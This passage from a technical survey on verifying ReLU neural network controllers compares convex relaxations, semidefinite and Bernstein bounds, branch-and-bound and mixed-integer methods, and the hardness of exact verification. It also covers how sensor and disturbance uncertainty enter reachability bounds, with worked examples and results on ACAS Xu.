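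This approach would not be exact even with unlimited time. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that relaxing all neurons of a layer together still gives inexact bounds for some ReLU networks, and that the error can be arbitrarily large. In their example, the first layer's outputs (h1, h2) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains (1, 1), which is halfway between them. If the later layers compute |h1 − 1| + |h2 − 1|, the relaxation gives a minimum of 0, while the true minimum is 1.

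The two-neuron network avoids this problem because its possible pairs (r1, r2) already form a triangle, which is convex. Mao and colleagues extend their result to relaxations that cover any fixed number of consecutive layers.

### Star sets

A star set stores relations as linear constraints on a shared list of variables. It consists of a center c, basis vectors v1, …, vm and constraints on the coefficients α1, …, αm:

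all points c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm with C·α ≤ d

A zonotope is a star whose only constraints keep each coefficient between −1 and 1. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues propagate stars through a network layer by layer in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. An affine layer changes the center and basis vectors but not the constraints, so it loses no precision. For each unstable neuron, the method adds one variable for the neuron's output and the three inequalities of the triangle.

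A neuron's range can be computed from a zonotope by simple addition, but a star requires solving two linear programs, one for each end of the range. These programs grow from layer to layer as constraints accumulate, but they let the method use every relation among earlier neurons when it bounds later ones.

However, the star method still encloses each new ReLU in its own triangle, so its upper bound in the example is still 3. The method in effect computes the best bound possible under the convex relaxation barrier, because it also uses LPs to compute the neuron ranges.

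Tighter bounds can let a verifier prove more properties. Tran and colleagues tested 17 true properties of ACAS Xu networks. The star method proved 16 of them, taking 5 to 14 seconds each on one processor core. In their own implementations of the other methods, zonotopes proved five, with each run taking about a tenth of a second or less, and DeepPoly proved six.

Stars can also give exact results if the analysis cuts the star in two where z = 0 and continues with both halves, instead of adding a triangle. In the example, this produces the four triangles of the input square. The number of stars can reach 2^N, but one of the ACAS Xu analyses ended with only 421.

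### Quadratic constraints

Linear inequalities can only enclose ReLU, but three quadratic or linear ones describe it exactly:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r·(z − r) ≥ 0

The first two conditions make r·(z − r) zero or negative, so the third forces it to be zero. Then r is either 0 or z, and by the first two conditions it must be the larger of the two.

These constraints are exact but not convex, so a solver can't handle them efficiently. The standard remedy is to introduce a new variable for the product of each pair of original variables and arrange the new variables in a matrix. All the constraints are then linear in the matrix entries, but the entries must really be products, which is the same as requiring the matrix to have rank 1. Dropping this rank condition makes the problem convex, as *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes.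 The matrix must still be positive semidefinite, meaning that its entries never imply a negative value for the square of any weighted sum of the variables. The resulting problem is a semidefinite program (SDP).

In the example, the constraints x1² ≤ 1 and x2² ≤ 1 describe the input square. They imply

z1² + z2² = 2·x1² + 2·x2² ≤ 4

which is a disk of radius 2. The disk is larger than the diamond but fits inside the square of separate ranges. On the disk, |z1| + |z2| is at most 2√2, so r1 + r2 ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The semidefinite program gives exactly this bound. It improves on the triangles' bound of 3 even though each ReLU still has its own constraints, because the matrix links the squares of z1 and z2 through the inputs.

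We can tighten this by adding constraints that involve two neurons at once. Let n = r − z, the amount by which ReLU raises its input. r and n are never negative, so the products r1·r2, r1·n2, n1·r2 and n1·n2 aren't either. Adding these four conditions lowers the bound to 4/√3, or about 2.31.

Conditions of this type can matter far more in larger networks. *(DNN)^2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which omitting the requirement that all matrix entries be nonnegative produced relative errors between 100 and 10,000.

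The matrix has an entry for every pair of variables, so its size grows with the square of the number of neurons. According to *SDP-CROWN* (2025), existing solvers take roughly cubic time and don't scale to medium-sized models. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, put the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden neurons, the matrix has about 47,000 distinct entries. That is feasible, but it takes a lot of computation when every bound requires its own program.

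### Bernstein polynomials

We can also replace ReLU with curves that follow it more closely than straight lines do. *BERN-NN-IBF*, by Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues, bounds each neuron's output above and below with two polynomials in the network's inputs. It carries these bounds through each layer by adding and multiplying polynomials.

The method writes these polynomials in Bernstein form, which expresses each polynomial as a weighted average of its coefficients, with weights that depend on the input. The polynomial's value therefore lies between the smallest and largest coefficients, so the method can bound it without optimization.

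On the range [−2, 2], the quadratic Bernstein polynomial above ReLU is (z + 2)²/8. At z = 0 it allows an output of 0.5, while the triangle allows 1. Adding the two polynomials in the example gives

r1 + r2 ≤ x1 + 1 + (x1² + x2²)/4

The upper bound is 2.5, the largest coefficient of the right side. The lower bound is worse. Fatnassi and colleagues choose a quadratic lower curve that minimizes the area between it and ReLU, and here that curve is z·(z + 2)/4. The smallest coefficient of the sum is −1, so that is the lower bound, although the sum never falls below −0.5 and the true minimum is 0.

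When the method uses quadratics, each ReLU layer doubles the polynomial's degree, and the number of coefficients is (degree + 1) raised to the number of inputs. For a network with five inputs and six hidden layers, like those of ACAS Xu, the degree would reach 64 and a single polynomial would have about 1.2 billion coefficients. Fatnassi and colleagues avoid storing all of them with a more compact representation and special routines for graphics processors. Even so, Bernstein bounds look best suited to shallow controllers with few inputs.

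| Method | What it stores | What it solves | How the cost grows | Upper bound in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of k neurons | Linear inequalities for each group | A convex hull per group, then linear programs | Exponentially with k, and with the number of groups | 2 |
| Star set | Center, basis vectors, linear constraints | Two linear programs per neuron range | One variable and three constraints per unstable neuron | 3 |
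| Quadratic constraints, separate neurons | A matrix of pairwise products | One semidefinite program per bound | Matrix size quadratic, time roughly cubic | 2.41 |
| Quadratic constraints, with products across neurons | The same matrix, with more constraints | One larger semidefinite program per bound | As above, plus constraints for each pair | 2.31 |
| Bernstein polynomials | Coefficients of two polynomials per neuron | Nothing; the extreme coefficients are the bounds | Exponentially with inputs and depth | 2.5 |

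The last column depends heavily on the example. The joint relaxation is exact here because the layer's only two neurons fit in one group. In a layer of 50 neurons, it would leave out most relations between groups, while a semidefinite program has a matrix entry for every pair of neurons.

### Semidefinite bounds for ACAS Xu

In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) tested how much quadratic constraints can tighten the bounds for a real controller. Their method for ReLU networks adds three components in turn.

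The method starts with the exact description of each ReLU. It uses interval propagation to compute an initial range for every neuron, then removes stable neurons by replacing them with 0 or z, which leaves a smaller matrix. It adds the ranges of the remaining neurons to the program as further quadratic constraints.

A complete set of quadratic constraints exists for repeated ReLUs, but applying it to all hidden neurons at once would take too much computation. Khalife and colleagues divide the unstable neurons into blocks of at most ten and couple the neurons within each block using a simplified version of the constraints, which includes the products of r and n described above. A block can contain neurons from different layers, or neurons from the same layer whose incoming weights point in similar directions.

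The last part of the method, polytope propagation, replaces the loose interval ranges inside the network. For each hidden layer, the method chooses a set of directions and solves one semidefinite program per direction to find how far the layer's outputs can extend that way. The results define a polytope around the outputs. For each neuron in the next layer, the method then solves two linear programs to find the smallest and largest pre-activation over this polytope, and keeps the tighter of the new and old limits. The narrower ranges make more neurons stable and tighten the polytope for the following layer.

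The experiment used the directions of the individual neurons plus the 25 directions that matter most for the next layer's weights (the leading singular vectors of those weights). This step uses the exact description without coupling because it requires solving so many programs.

Khalife and colleagues computed output ranges over the input set of ACAS Xu property 1 and averaged their widths over the networks. The table shows results for the first of the five outputs. NNV is the tool built on star sets, and CORA used zonotopes.

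| Method | Average width of the first output | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 93.1 | 258 s per output bound, plus polytope propagation |
| Exact description and coupling | 128.2 | 239 s per output bound |
| Exact description only | 182.2 | 8.3 s per output bound |
| NNV | 332.0 | 5.9 s per network |
| α-CROWN | 373.3 | 3.1 s per network |
| CORA | 5,241.5 | 0.16 s per network |

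The ratios are almost the same for the other four outputs. α-CROWN's intervals are 3.8 to 4 times as wide as the full method's, and NNV's are 3.4 to 3.6 times as wide.

The full method takes about 2,580 seconds, or 43 minutes, to compute all ten bounds for a network, two for each of its five outputs. α-CROWN takes 3.1 seconds per network, so the full method takes more than 800 times as long.

Polytope propagation adds to this. The average time per direction rose from 0.03 seconds in the first layer to 14.2 seconds in the sixth. If all 50 neurons in the sixth layer were unstable, solving two directions for each neuron sequentially would take about 24 minutes. The programs within a layer are independent, though, so Khalife and colleagues ran them in parallel.

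The exact description is the fastest component and provides most of the improvement, halving the width of α-CROWN's interval in about 83 seconds per network. Adding coupling narrows the interval by another 30% but multiplies the time by 29. Polytope propagation narrows it by a further 27%. Its effect is greatest deep in the network, where interval errors have accumulated over the most layers. It reduces the average neuron range by 39% in the fifth hidden layer and 62% in the sixth.

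Adding directions for pairs of neurons raised the reduction in the deepest layer to 96–98%. A layer of 50 neurons has up to 4,900 such directions, so adding them routinely would take a great deal of computation.

### Comparing methods for equal time

All the widths in the table come from a single pass over the whole input set. This is a reasonable way to compare relaxations, but it shows little about which tool gives the best answer in a given time. A faster tool can cut the input set into smaller boxes, bound each one and combine the results. In the 43 minutes that the semidefinite programs need, α-CROWN could run about 830 times. Cutting each of the five input ranges into three parts gives 243 boxes, which would take α-CROWN under 13 minutes even if run one at a time.

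Khalife and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier such as α,β-CROWN, which splits problems in this way, can find tighter or even exact output sets given enough time. They don't report what it achieves in 43 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show that their method is the better use of that time. I expect splitting would close much of the gap, because there are only five inputs.

But splitting doesn't always make up for a loose relaxation. Chiu and colleagues compared methods, giving each up to 150 seconds per image. Their method derives linear bounds from a semidefinite relaxation without solving the full semidefinite program. On one digit classifier, α-CROWN alone certified none of the test images, and adding splitting raised this only to 2.5%. Their method certified 90.5% in a single pass that took 4.4 seconds on average, and 96.5% with splitting.

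These results strongly favor tighter relaxations, but the setting also favors them. The input sets were round (all images within a given Euclidean distance), which suits semidefinite bounds much better than α-CROWN's boxes, and each image has hundreds of inputs. Even in this setting, splitting with the simpler bounds certified 12.5% of images on one network, compared with 9% for an earlier semidefinite method.

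*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) combines the two approaches by using joint constraints inside a splitting search. Mao and colleagues prove that multi-neuron relaxations become exact with the input set split into strictly fewer parts than relaxations that treat each neuron separately. Whether this saves time depends on how much longer each part takes.

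Reusing the neuron bounds from polytope propagation in α-CROWN is probably the most practical way to combine the two methods. When Khalife and colleagues gave α-CROWN these bounds, its output intervals became about 33% narrower. Bounds computed for the whole input set remain valid for every smaller box inside it, so a tool can run the slow polytope computation once and reuse the results for each box.

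Some specifications don't need this precision. ACAS Xu property 1 only requires the first output to be at most 1,500, so an interval 373 wide proves it as well as one 93 wide, provided both lie below the limit. Tran and colleagues proved the property on one of the networks with zonotopes in 0.07 seconds. Tighter bounds matter more when the true output comes close to the limit, or when the output set feeds into another calculation that would enlarge the error.

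## Splitting the problem: exactness, speed and their limits

The two-neuron network never outputs more than 2, but relaxing each neuron with its own triangle gives an upper bound of 3, which is too loose to prove a limit of 2.5. A verifier can prove that limit with the same relaxation by using branch and bound, which divides the inputs into cases and bounds each one separately. The neurons' ranges are usually narrower within a case, so the triangles are smaller and the bound is tighter. If a case is still inconclusive, the verifier divides it again.

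### Halving the input box

Li and colleagues describe the version that α,β-CROWN uses for control problems. The verifier keeps a list of boxes, which starts with only the full input box. It takes a batch from the list and computes a bound for each box. It discards the boxes whose bounds prove the specification, cuts the others in half and puts the halves back on the list. If the list becomes empty, the specification holds everywhere. The verifier also looks for counterexamples inside the boxes and returns "unknown" if it runs out of time.

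In the example, suppose we halve the range of x1. Where x1 lies between 0 and 1, both pre-activations range from −1 to 2, so each upper line is (2/3)·(z + 1). Adding the two lines gives

r1 + r2 ≤ (2/3)·(z1 + z2 + 2) = (4/3)·(x1 + 1) ≤ 8/3

The bound on the other half is 4/3, so the bound for the whole square falls from 3 to 8/3. Halving x2 as well gives four boxes. In the box where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, z1 is never negative, so r1 equals z1 and only the second neuron needs a triangle. The bound there is 5/2, and no other box has a larger bound.

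The choice of which input to halve affects the result. The simplest rule is to halve the longest side of the box. Li and colleagues usually prefer to multiply each side's length by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound, and halve the input with the largest product. After the first cut, the longest-side rule halves x2 and gives a bound of 5/2, which leaves no margin below the limit of 2.5. The linear bound (4/3)·(x1 + 1) doesn't depend on x2, so the coefficient-based rule halves x1 again and gives 12/5, which proves the limit with three boxes.

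For networks with one layer, Anderson and colleagues prove that dividing the input set never loosens the linear-programming bound, and that the remaining error is at most a constant times the diameter of the largest part. Finer division can therefore make the error as small as we like, but may never bring it to zero. For example, on a small box at the corner (1, 1) with sides of length v and w, the bound is 2 + vw/(v + w), which is always above 2 because z2 changes sign inside the box. If the limit were exactly 2, the search would never finish.

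Halving the range of each of d inputs once creates 2^d boxes. This gives 32 boxes for a controller with five inputs, but far too many for an image with hundreds of pixels.

### Splitting on a neuron's sign

A verifier can also split on whether an unstable neuron's pre-activation z is negative. ReLU returns 0 if z is negative and z otherwise, so neither case needs a triangle relaxation for that neuron. Once the sign of every unstable neuron's pre-activation is fixed, the network is affine and the bound can be exact. In the example, the four sign cases are the four triangles from the first section, and they give the exact maximum of 2.

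Splitting on only one neuron doesn't help here. If z1 is at least 0, z2 can still be anywhere between −2 and 2, and the upper bound becomes 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which is 3 at (1, 1).

| Cases | Upper bound in the example |
|---|---|
| Whole square | 3 |
| Two boxes, halving x1 | 8/3 ≈ 2.67 |
| Four boxes, halving x1 and x2 | 5/2 |
| Four boxes, cutting x1 into quarters | 12/5 |
| Two cases, by the sign of z1 | 3 |
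| Four cases, by both signs | 2 |

Sign splitting always finishes, because a network has finitely many neurons, but k unstable neurons can require 2^k cases, so the order of the splits matters a lot. Anderson and colleagues derive a rule for choosing a single split in a one-layer network. For each neuron with a positive output weight, they multiply the weight by the largest gap between ReLU and its upper line, −ul/(u − l). The sum of these products is an upper bound on the relaxation's error. Splitting on a neuron removes its product from the sum, so the rule picks the neuron with the largest product. In the example, one split lowers the bound from 2 to 1, although the actual error stays at 1.

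They tested the rule on a flower classifier with four inputs and three ReLU outputs. Splitting on the neuron it recommended certified all ten test inputs, while splitting on either of the other two certified none. Solving the two cases took 0.48 seconds on average, compared with 0.26 seconds for the undivided problem.

For deeper networks, some verifiers quickly estimate how much splitting each neuron would help, compute actual bounds for the few most promising neurons, and split on the best one.

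### Sign constraints in β-CROWN

In a sign case, the possible inputs fill only part of the box. An LP solver can include the sign as an extra constraint, but ordinary back-substitution ends by minimizing over the whole box. In the example, the output is 2·x1 when both pre-activations are at least 0. Its minimum in that case is 0, but its minimum over the whole square is −2.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this by adding the constraints to the bound with adjustable multipliers. For this case the method minimizes

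2·x1 − β1·z1 − β2·z2, with β1 ≥ 0 and β2 ≥ 0

Both pre-activations are nonnegative here, so the subtracted terms can only lower the expression. Its minimum over the whole square is therefore a valid lower bound on the output. Substituting the formulas for z1 and z2 gives a minimum of

−|2 − β1 − β2| − |β1 − β2|

This is −2 when both multipliers are 0, as before, and rises to the exact answer, 0, when both are 1. For a neuron on its negative side, the method adds β·z instead of subtracting it. In a network with several layers, it inserts each neuron's term when back-substitution reaches that neuron's layer.

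The method adjusts the multipliers and the slopes of the lower lines by gradient steps. Any nonnegative multipliers give a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time. If the neuron ranges are fixed, the best multipliers and slopes give the same bound as an LP solver that includes the sign constraints.

The multipliers also help detect cases that contain no inputs. On the smaller square from the first section, z1 is always at least 0.2, so the case z1 < 0 is empty. Adding β1·z1 raises the case's lower bound by at least 0.2·β1, and β1 can grow without limit, so the verifier soon discards the case. Without the sign constraints, bound propagation misses many empty cases, and the search may not be complete unless another method checks for them.

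All cases use the same weights and differ only in their neuron ranges, signs, slopes and multipliers. A graphics processor can therefore do the same matrix multiplications for thousands of cases at once, whereas LP solvers are hard to run this way. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes simultaneously. On image classifiers, Wang and colleagues found that their search was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with an LP solver.

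Wang and colleagues also stopped β-CROWN's search early and compared its bounds with those of a semidefinite method. β-CROWN certified more images in about a thousandth of the time. Chiu and colleagues found the opposite ranking, but on round input sets rather than the boxes Wang and colleagues used. Boxes are also more common for controllers.

### Removing cases before bounding them

The number of cases can double with every split, even when the bounds are faster to compute. Several newer methods use information from earlier bounds to avoid some of these cases.

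Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, reuse the results of finished cases. Let s_i be 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive. Suppose the search has proved the specification for all inputs that make neurons 1 and 3 inactive. Any counterexample must then make at least one of them active, so

s1 + s3 ≥ 1

This kind of extra inequality is called a cutting plane, and the verifier can add it to every remaining case. Some inputs may violate it, but the specification already holds for them.

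An inequality about k neurons rules out one in every 2^k sign patterns, so inequalities with fewer neurons are more useful. Zhou's group shortens them by dropping neurons the proof didn't need, and collects more by searching many shallow trees of cases beforehand. Earlier methods took their cutting planes from a general mixed-integer solver, which may find none in time on a large network. The new method generated hundreds of useful cutting planes during a search and verified more problems than other leading verifiers on a wide range of benchmarks, including large image classifiers.

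*Clip-and-Verify* removes parts of the input box instead. In the example, the first bound on the whole square was r1 + r2 ≤ x1 + 2. A counterexample to the limit of 2.5 would need x1 + 2 > 2.5, or x1 > 0.5, so the verifier can discard the other three quarters of the square. On the remaining quarter, the upper bound is 12/5, which proves the limit without splitting.

When the inputs are constrained by a box and one linear inequality, a simple formula gives the new limit for each input. The method sets the other inputs to the values that make the inequality easiest to satisfy, then solves for the remaining one. It then evaluates each neuron's existing linear bounds on the smaller box, without deriving new ones. On a network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per case, while propagating the bounds again could take 10 seconds.

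A second version, called complete clipping, keeps the inequalities themselves and uses them to tighten each neuron's range directly. Like β-CROWN, it attaches a multiplier to each inequality, but it finds the best value of each multiplier in turn by sorting, whereas β-CROWN adjusts them all together by gradient steps. One round took 0.0028 seconds, versus 2.47 seconds for an LP solver of similar accuracy. In the best cases, clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96%.

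*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) splits the input set along slanted planes. Its example is a network that computes max(x, y) as x + max(0, y − x), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The output never exceeds 1, but the linear upper bound is 3/2, and repeatedly halving the range of x never brings the bound down to 1. One cut along the line y = x fixes the sign of the neuron's input on each side, which is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1.

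In the first layer, such a cut is the same as a sign split. A deeper neuron's pre-activation isn't a linear function of the inputs, so the method uses the neuron's linear lower and upper bounds to create up to three regions: one where the lower bound is at least 0, one where the upper bound is at most 0, and one in between where the sign remains unknown. It also solves small linear programs over the inputs alone to find the limits of each region.

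On ACAS Xu, Hjort and Rezine compared their tool, DCut, with ReluVal, a 2018 verifier that splits one input at a time. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.5% of the problems. In one, it finished with 64 verified subproblems while ReluVal needed 33,000. However, DCut was faster in only 11.6% of the problems, because solving its linear programs takes time. Better cuts will save time only if they can be computed faster, perhaps inside a verifier that runs on a graphics processor.

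### Exact mixed-integer encodings

An alternative is to write the whole network as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and let a general solver do the splitting. Each unstable neuron with range [l, u] gets a switch s that must be 0 or 1:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·s, r ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

The encoding is exact because the second and fourth conditions force r to equal z when s = 1, and the first and third force r to be 0 when s = 0.

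The solver starts by allowing each switch to take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating s from the inequalities gives exactly the triangle, so the first upper bound in the example is 3. One solution that reaches this bound has x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and both switches at 0.75. The solver then does a sign split by picking a switch with a fractional value and fixing it to 0 and 1 in separate cases.

The limits l and u appear in the inequalities, so loose neuron ranges make the solver start from larger triangles and explore more cases. Loose ranges also create switches for neurons that are actually stable. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, measured the effect on 100 controllers, each with six layers of ten neurons. They chained four time steps of each controller and its linear plant into one 240-neuron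 network and asked how far the final state could extend in one direction.

| Source of the neuron ranges | Time to compute the ranges | Time to solve the exact program | Solved within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 |
| CROWN | 1.35 s | 933 s | 73 |
| α-CROWN | 65 s | 572 s | 82 |
| Linear programs with triangles | 9.4 s | 423 s | 86 |
| Linear programs with a tighter relaxation | 85 s | 272 s | 96 |
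| Exact mixed-integer programs | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 100 |

The solving times are averages over the networks that the solver finished with every set of ranges. Exact ranges make the final program about 170 times faster than interval ranges do, but for a single direction, computing them takes longer than the time they save. The tighter linear programs give the lowest total for a single direction, about 357 seconds. Because the ranges can be reused for other directions, exact ranges take less time overall when there are four or more directions to check.

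Tight ranges help more in deeper networks. For controllers with a single layer of 60 neurons, the solver finished all 100 problems even with interval ranges, averaging 63 seconds.

### Choosing how many neurons to treat exactly

A verifier can also mix exact neurons and triangles in one calculation by using a hybrid zonotope. This is a zonotope in which some error terms can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations can link the terms. Each choice of values for the two-valued terms gives one convex piece, so a set with b such terms can describe up to 2^b pieces without listing them.

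*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes the exact output set by using one two-valued term for every unstable ReLU. To limit computation, the user caps the number of these terms at N. The method then treats the N unstable neurons with the largest triangle areas (−l·u/2) exactly and uses triangles for the rest. The result is sound for every N, never gets looser as N grows, and is exact once N reaches the number of unstable neurons.

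In the example, the upper bound is 3 with N = 0 or N = 1, and 2 with N = 2. An extra exact neuron never makes the bound worse, but may not improve it. The area rule also doesn't account for how strongly a neuron affects the output, while the rule by Anderson and colleagues does. Zhang and Xu note that their method could use other rankings.

The method was tested on two carts connected by springs and dampers, with small recurrent ReLU networks (which keep a memory between time steps) for both the controller and the carts' dynamics. By the fifth step there were nine unstable neurons, so N = 9 gave the exact set of states. With N = 2, the computed sets were visibly larger.

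Building a hybrid zonotope takes much less computation than analyzing it. Checking whether it overlaps an unsafe region requires solving a mixed-integer program that includes all of its binary variables, so N mainly limits how hard this check is.

### How hard is exact verification?

All the exact methods above can take exponential time, and there is strong evidence that no method can avoid this for every network. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that produces a forbidden output is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a fast algorithm for always deciding whether one exists would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Sälzer and Lange proved in 2021 that the problem is NP-complete even for very simple networks, as *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian,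 2026) recounts.

Soltanalian's construction shows why finding a ReLU network's maximum output is hard. It encodes a logical formula of m clauses, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true. Each network input lies between 0 and 1 and represents a true-or-false variable. Four ReLUs per clause add 1/3 to the output if the clause is satisfied and 0 if it isn't. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the best true-or-false assignment, so the maximum is m/3 if some assignment satisfies the whole formula and lower otherwise. Finding the maximum therefore determines whether the formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem.

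This also limits how tight a fast overapproximation can be. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that can be fully satisfied from those in which no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. The corresponding networks have a maximum output of m/3 in the first case and at most 0.9·m/3 in the second. A fast method whose upper bound was always within 10% of the true maximum could distinguish the two cases, so no such method exists unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm.

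Soltanalian proved in July 2026 that exact verification can remain hard even after random noise is added to a network's weights. The hardness therefore doesn't always depend on perfectly aligned weights that never occur in practice. Some other problems that are hard only in the worst case do become easy with noise. Soltanalian adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias, with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, and then rounds the results. If an exact verifier had polynomial average running time on the noisy versions of every network, fast randomized algorithms would exist for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This is true even for networks with one hidden layer.

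The proof uses the 10% gap between the two kinds of formula, which produces a gap in the network's output that grows in proportion to the number of clauses. The total effect of the noise grows at the same rate but is almost always smaller than the output gap. It changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8), so the noisy network still encodes the original logic problem.

Neither result implies that a particular small controller is hard to verify. The hard networks have more inputs as the formulas grow, but a controller may have four or five inputs however many neurons it has. Soltanalian points out that the theorem does not rule out fast algorithms for a fixed number of inputs or a limited number of unstable neurons.

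With one hidden layer, a fixed number of inputs makes the problem much easier. The boundaries where neurons change sign are flat, and 60 of them divide a four-dimensional input space into at most 523,686 regions, compared with 2^60 (about 10^18) conceivable sign patterns. Soltanalian's experiments rely on the same fact. For networks with three inputs and 32 neurons, checking at most 8,436 points was enough to find the exact maximum.

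Deeper networks can have many more regions, and chaining time steps adds layers. The controllers in Sosnin and Tsay's experiment had only four inputs and 60 neurons, but with interval ranges, the solver still hadn't finished 24 of the 100 four-step problems after an hour. It finished all of them with exact ranges.

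## Input uncertainty: what is unknown and how it enters the bounds

So far, the limits of every input set have been given. For a real controller, an engineer has to choose them based on what is unknown. A speed sensor that reads too high and a gust of wind can both lead to a crash, but only the sensor error changes the network's input at that moment.

### Where the unknowns enter

We can add each kind of uncertainty to the closed-loop equation from the first section:

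s(t+1) = f(s(t), π(s(t) + e(t)), d(t), p)

Here e(t) is the error in the values the controller receives, d(t) is a disturbance to the plant, and p contains the plant's parameters. The initial state s(0) may be unknown too.

| What is unknown | Example | What it changes first |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | A rover starts somewhere in a square 1 m wide | The plant's state and the network's input, which still agree |
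| Sensor error | A speed reading is off by 0.1 m/s | Only the network's input |
| Perception error | A vision system misjudges an aircraft's distance from the centerline | Only the network's input, by an amount that depends on the scene |
| Disturbance of the plant | A gust of wind | Only the next state |
| Uncertain parameter | The mass of the load | Only the next state, in the same way at every step |

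When the initial state is unknown, a verifier must consider many starting points, but the controller still reads the true state from each one. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, put a box around a robot's estimated starting state and compute every state the robot could reach from inside that box. Sensing errors are one reason for the box, but they enter the calculation only at the start.

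Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, allow new errors at every step. Measurement noise changes the network's input, and process noise, their term for a disturbance, changes the next state. Both kinds of noise must have known limits, but their distributions can be unknown. At each step, the method computes the set of readings the network could receive and passes it to CROWN.

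A disturbance such as a gust moves the aircraft and so reaches the network through the next reading, which correctly reflects the new position. To bound the current command, a verifier needs only the possible states and the possible errors in reading them.

### Error as an extra input

From here on, x stands for the true values of the quantities the network reads, so the network receives x + e. Its first layer computes

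W(x + e) + b = W x + W e + b

The error e therefore behaves like a second group of inputs with the same weights as x. Any method from the earlier sections can bound the output of this enlarged network, with x in one set and e in another.

Suppose the true values in the running example are (0.5, 0) and each reading can be off by up to 0.1. Both pre-activations then lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so both neurons are active. Interval arithmetic gives [0.6, 1.4] for the output. Linear bounds keep track of the shared inputs, so the output simplifies to 2·(0.5 + e1), where e1 is the error in the first reading. This gives the exact range [0.8, 1.2].

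The same numbers apply if the sensor reads (0.5, 0) and the true values are unknown. The controller's command is then exactly 1, and the command it would have given with a perfect sensor lies in [0.8, 1.2].

Errors loosen the bounds more when neurons are unstable. If the true values can be anywhere in the original square, the readings range from −1.1 to 1.1 and the pre-activations from −2.2 to 2.2. Each upper line becomes 0.5·z + 1.1, so

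r1 + r2 ≤ x1 + e1 + 2.2 ≤ 3.3

Without sensor error, the bound was 3. A third of the increase comes from e1, and the rest from the larger triangles. The true maximum rises only from 2 to 2.2.

To bound the command alone, we could merge x and e into one larger box. Keeping them separate helps when a calculation needs both the command and the true state. For example, suppose x1 lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and x2 between −0.2 and 0.2, with the same error limit of 0.1. The error changes the command by exactly 2·e1, which is at most 0.2 in either direction. If we instead compute separate ranges for the command with the error, [1.2, 2], and without it, [1.4, 1.8], we can only bound the change by 0.6. The closed loop has the same problem because the next state depends on both the current state and the command.

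### Boxes, balls and polytopes

A box limits each error separately, so they can all reach their worst values together. A Euclidean ball limits the errors' combined size, and a polytope can describe other relations between them.

At the point (0.5, 0), z1 = x1 + x2 can deviate by up to 0.2 if each input error is at most 0.1 in absolute value (a box), by up to about 0.14 if the errors lie in a disk of radius 0.1, and by up to 0.1 if their absolute values add up to at most 0.1. All three bounds come from the closed formula for norm balls in the section on linear relaxations.

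Suppose both sensors share most of their error, so that e1 and e2 never differ by more than 0.02. Adding this condition to the box gives a polytope. The difference z2 = x1 − x2 then deviates by at most 0.02 instead of 0.2, because the shared error cancels. Finding the extremes over a general polytope requires solving a linear program (LP). Everett and colleagues report that using the closed formula for balls instead of an LP solver made their calculation about ten times faster, with the same bounds.

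A smaller shape also requires a stronger assumption about the sensors. The disk gives narrower ranges than the box, but the result is sound only if the two errors are never near their limits at the same time. A datasheet that lists a separate tolerance for each sensor justifies only the box.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with wrong readings

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) use command bounds to find every state from which a controller could fail. Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability assigns a value V(x, t) to each state and time. The value is the smallest safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, that the system would have before the end of the time horizon under the worst possible disturbances. A state is safe if its value is positive.

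Standard HJ analysis assumes that the controller knows the true state and picks the best command for it. Lin and colleagues avoid this assumption by analyzing a fixed controller. Their framework, RoVer-CoRe, merges the sensors, the state estimator and the controller into the plant, leaving only the disturbance and the error free to vary:

h(x, d, e) = f(x, π(x + e), d)

Here f gives the rate at which the state changes. Writing the estimate as x + e loses no generality if the limits on e cover every perception error, though larger limits make the analysis more conservative.

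The computation starts at the end of the horizon, where V equals the current safety margin, and works backward on a grid of states. At each grid point it needs the Hamiltonian,

H = min over d and e of ∇V · h(x, d, e)

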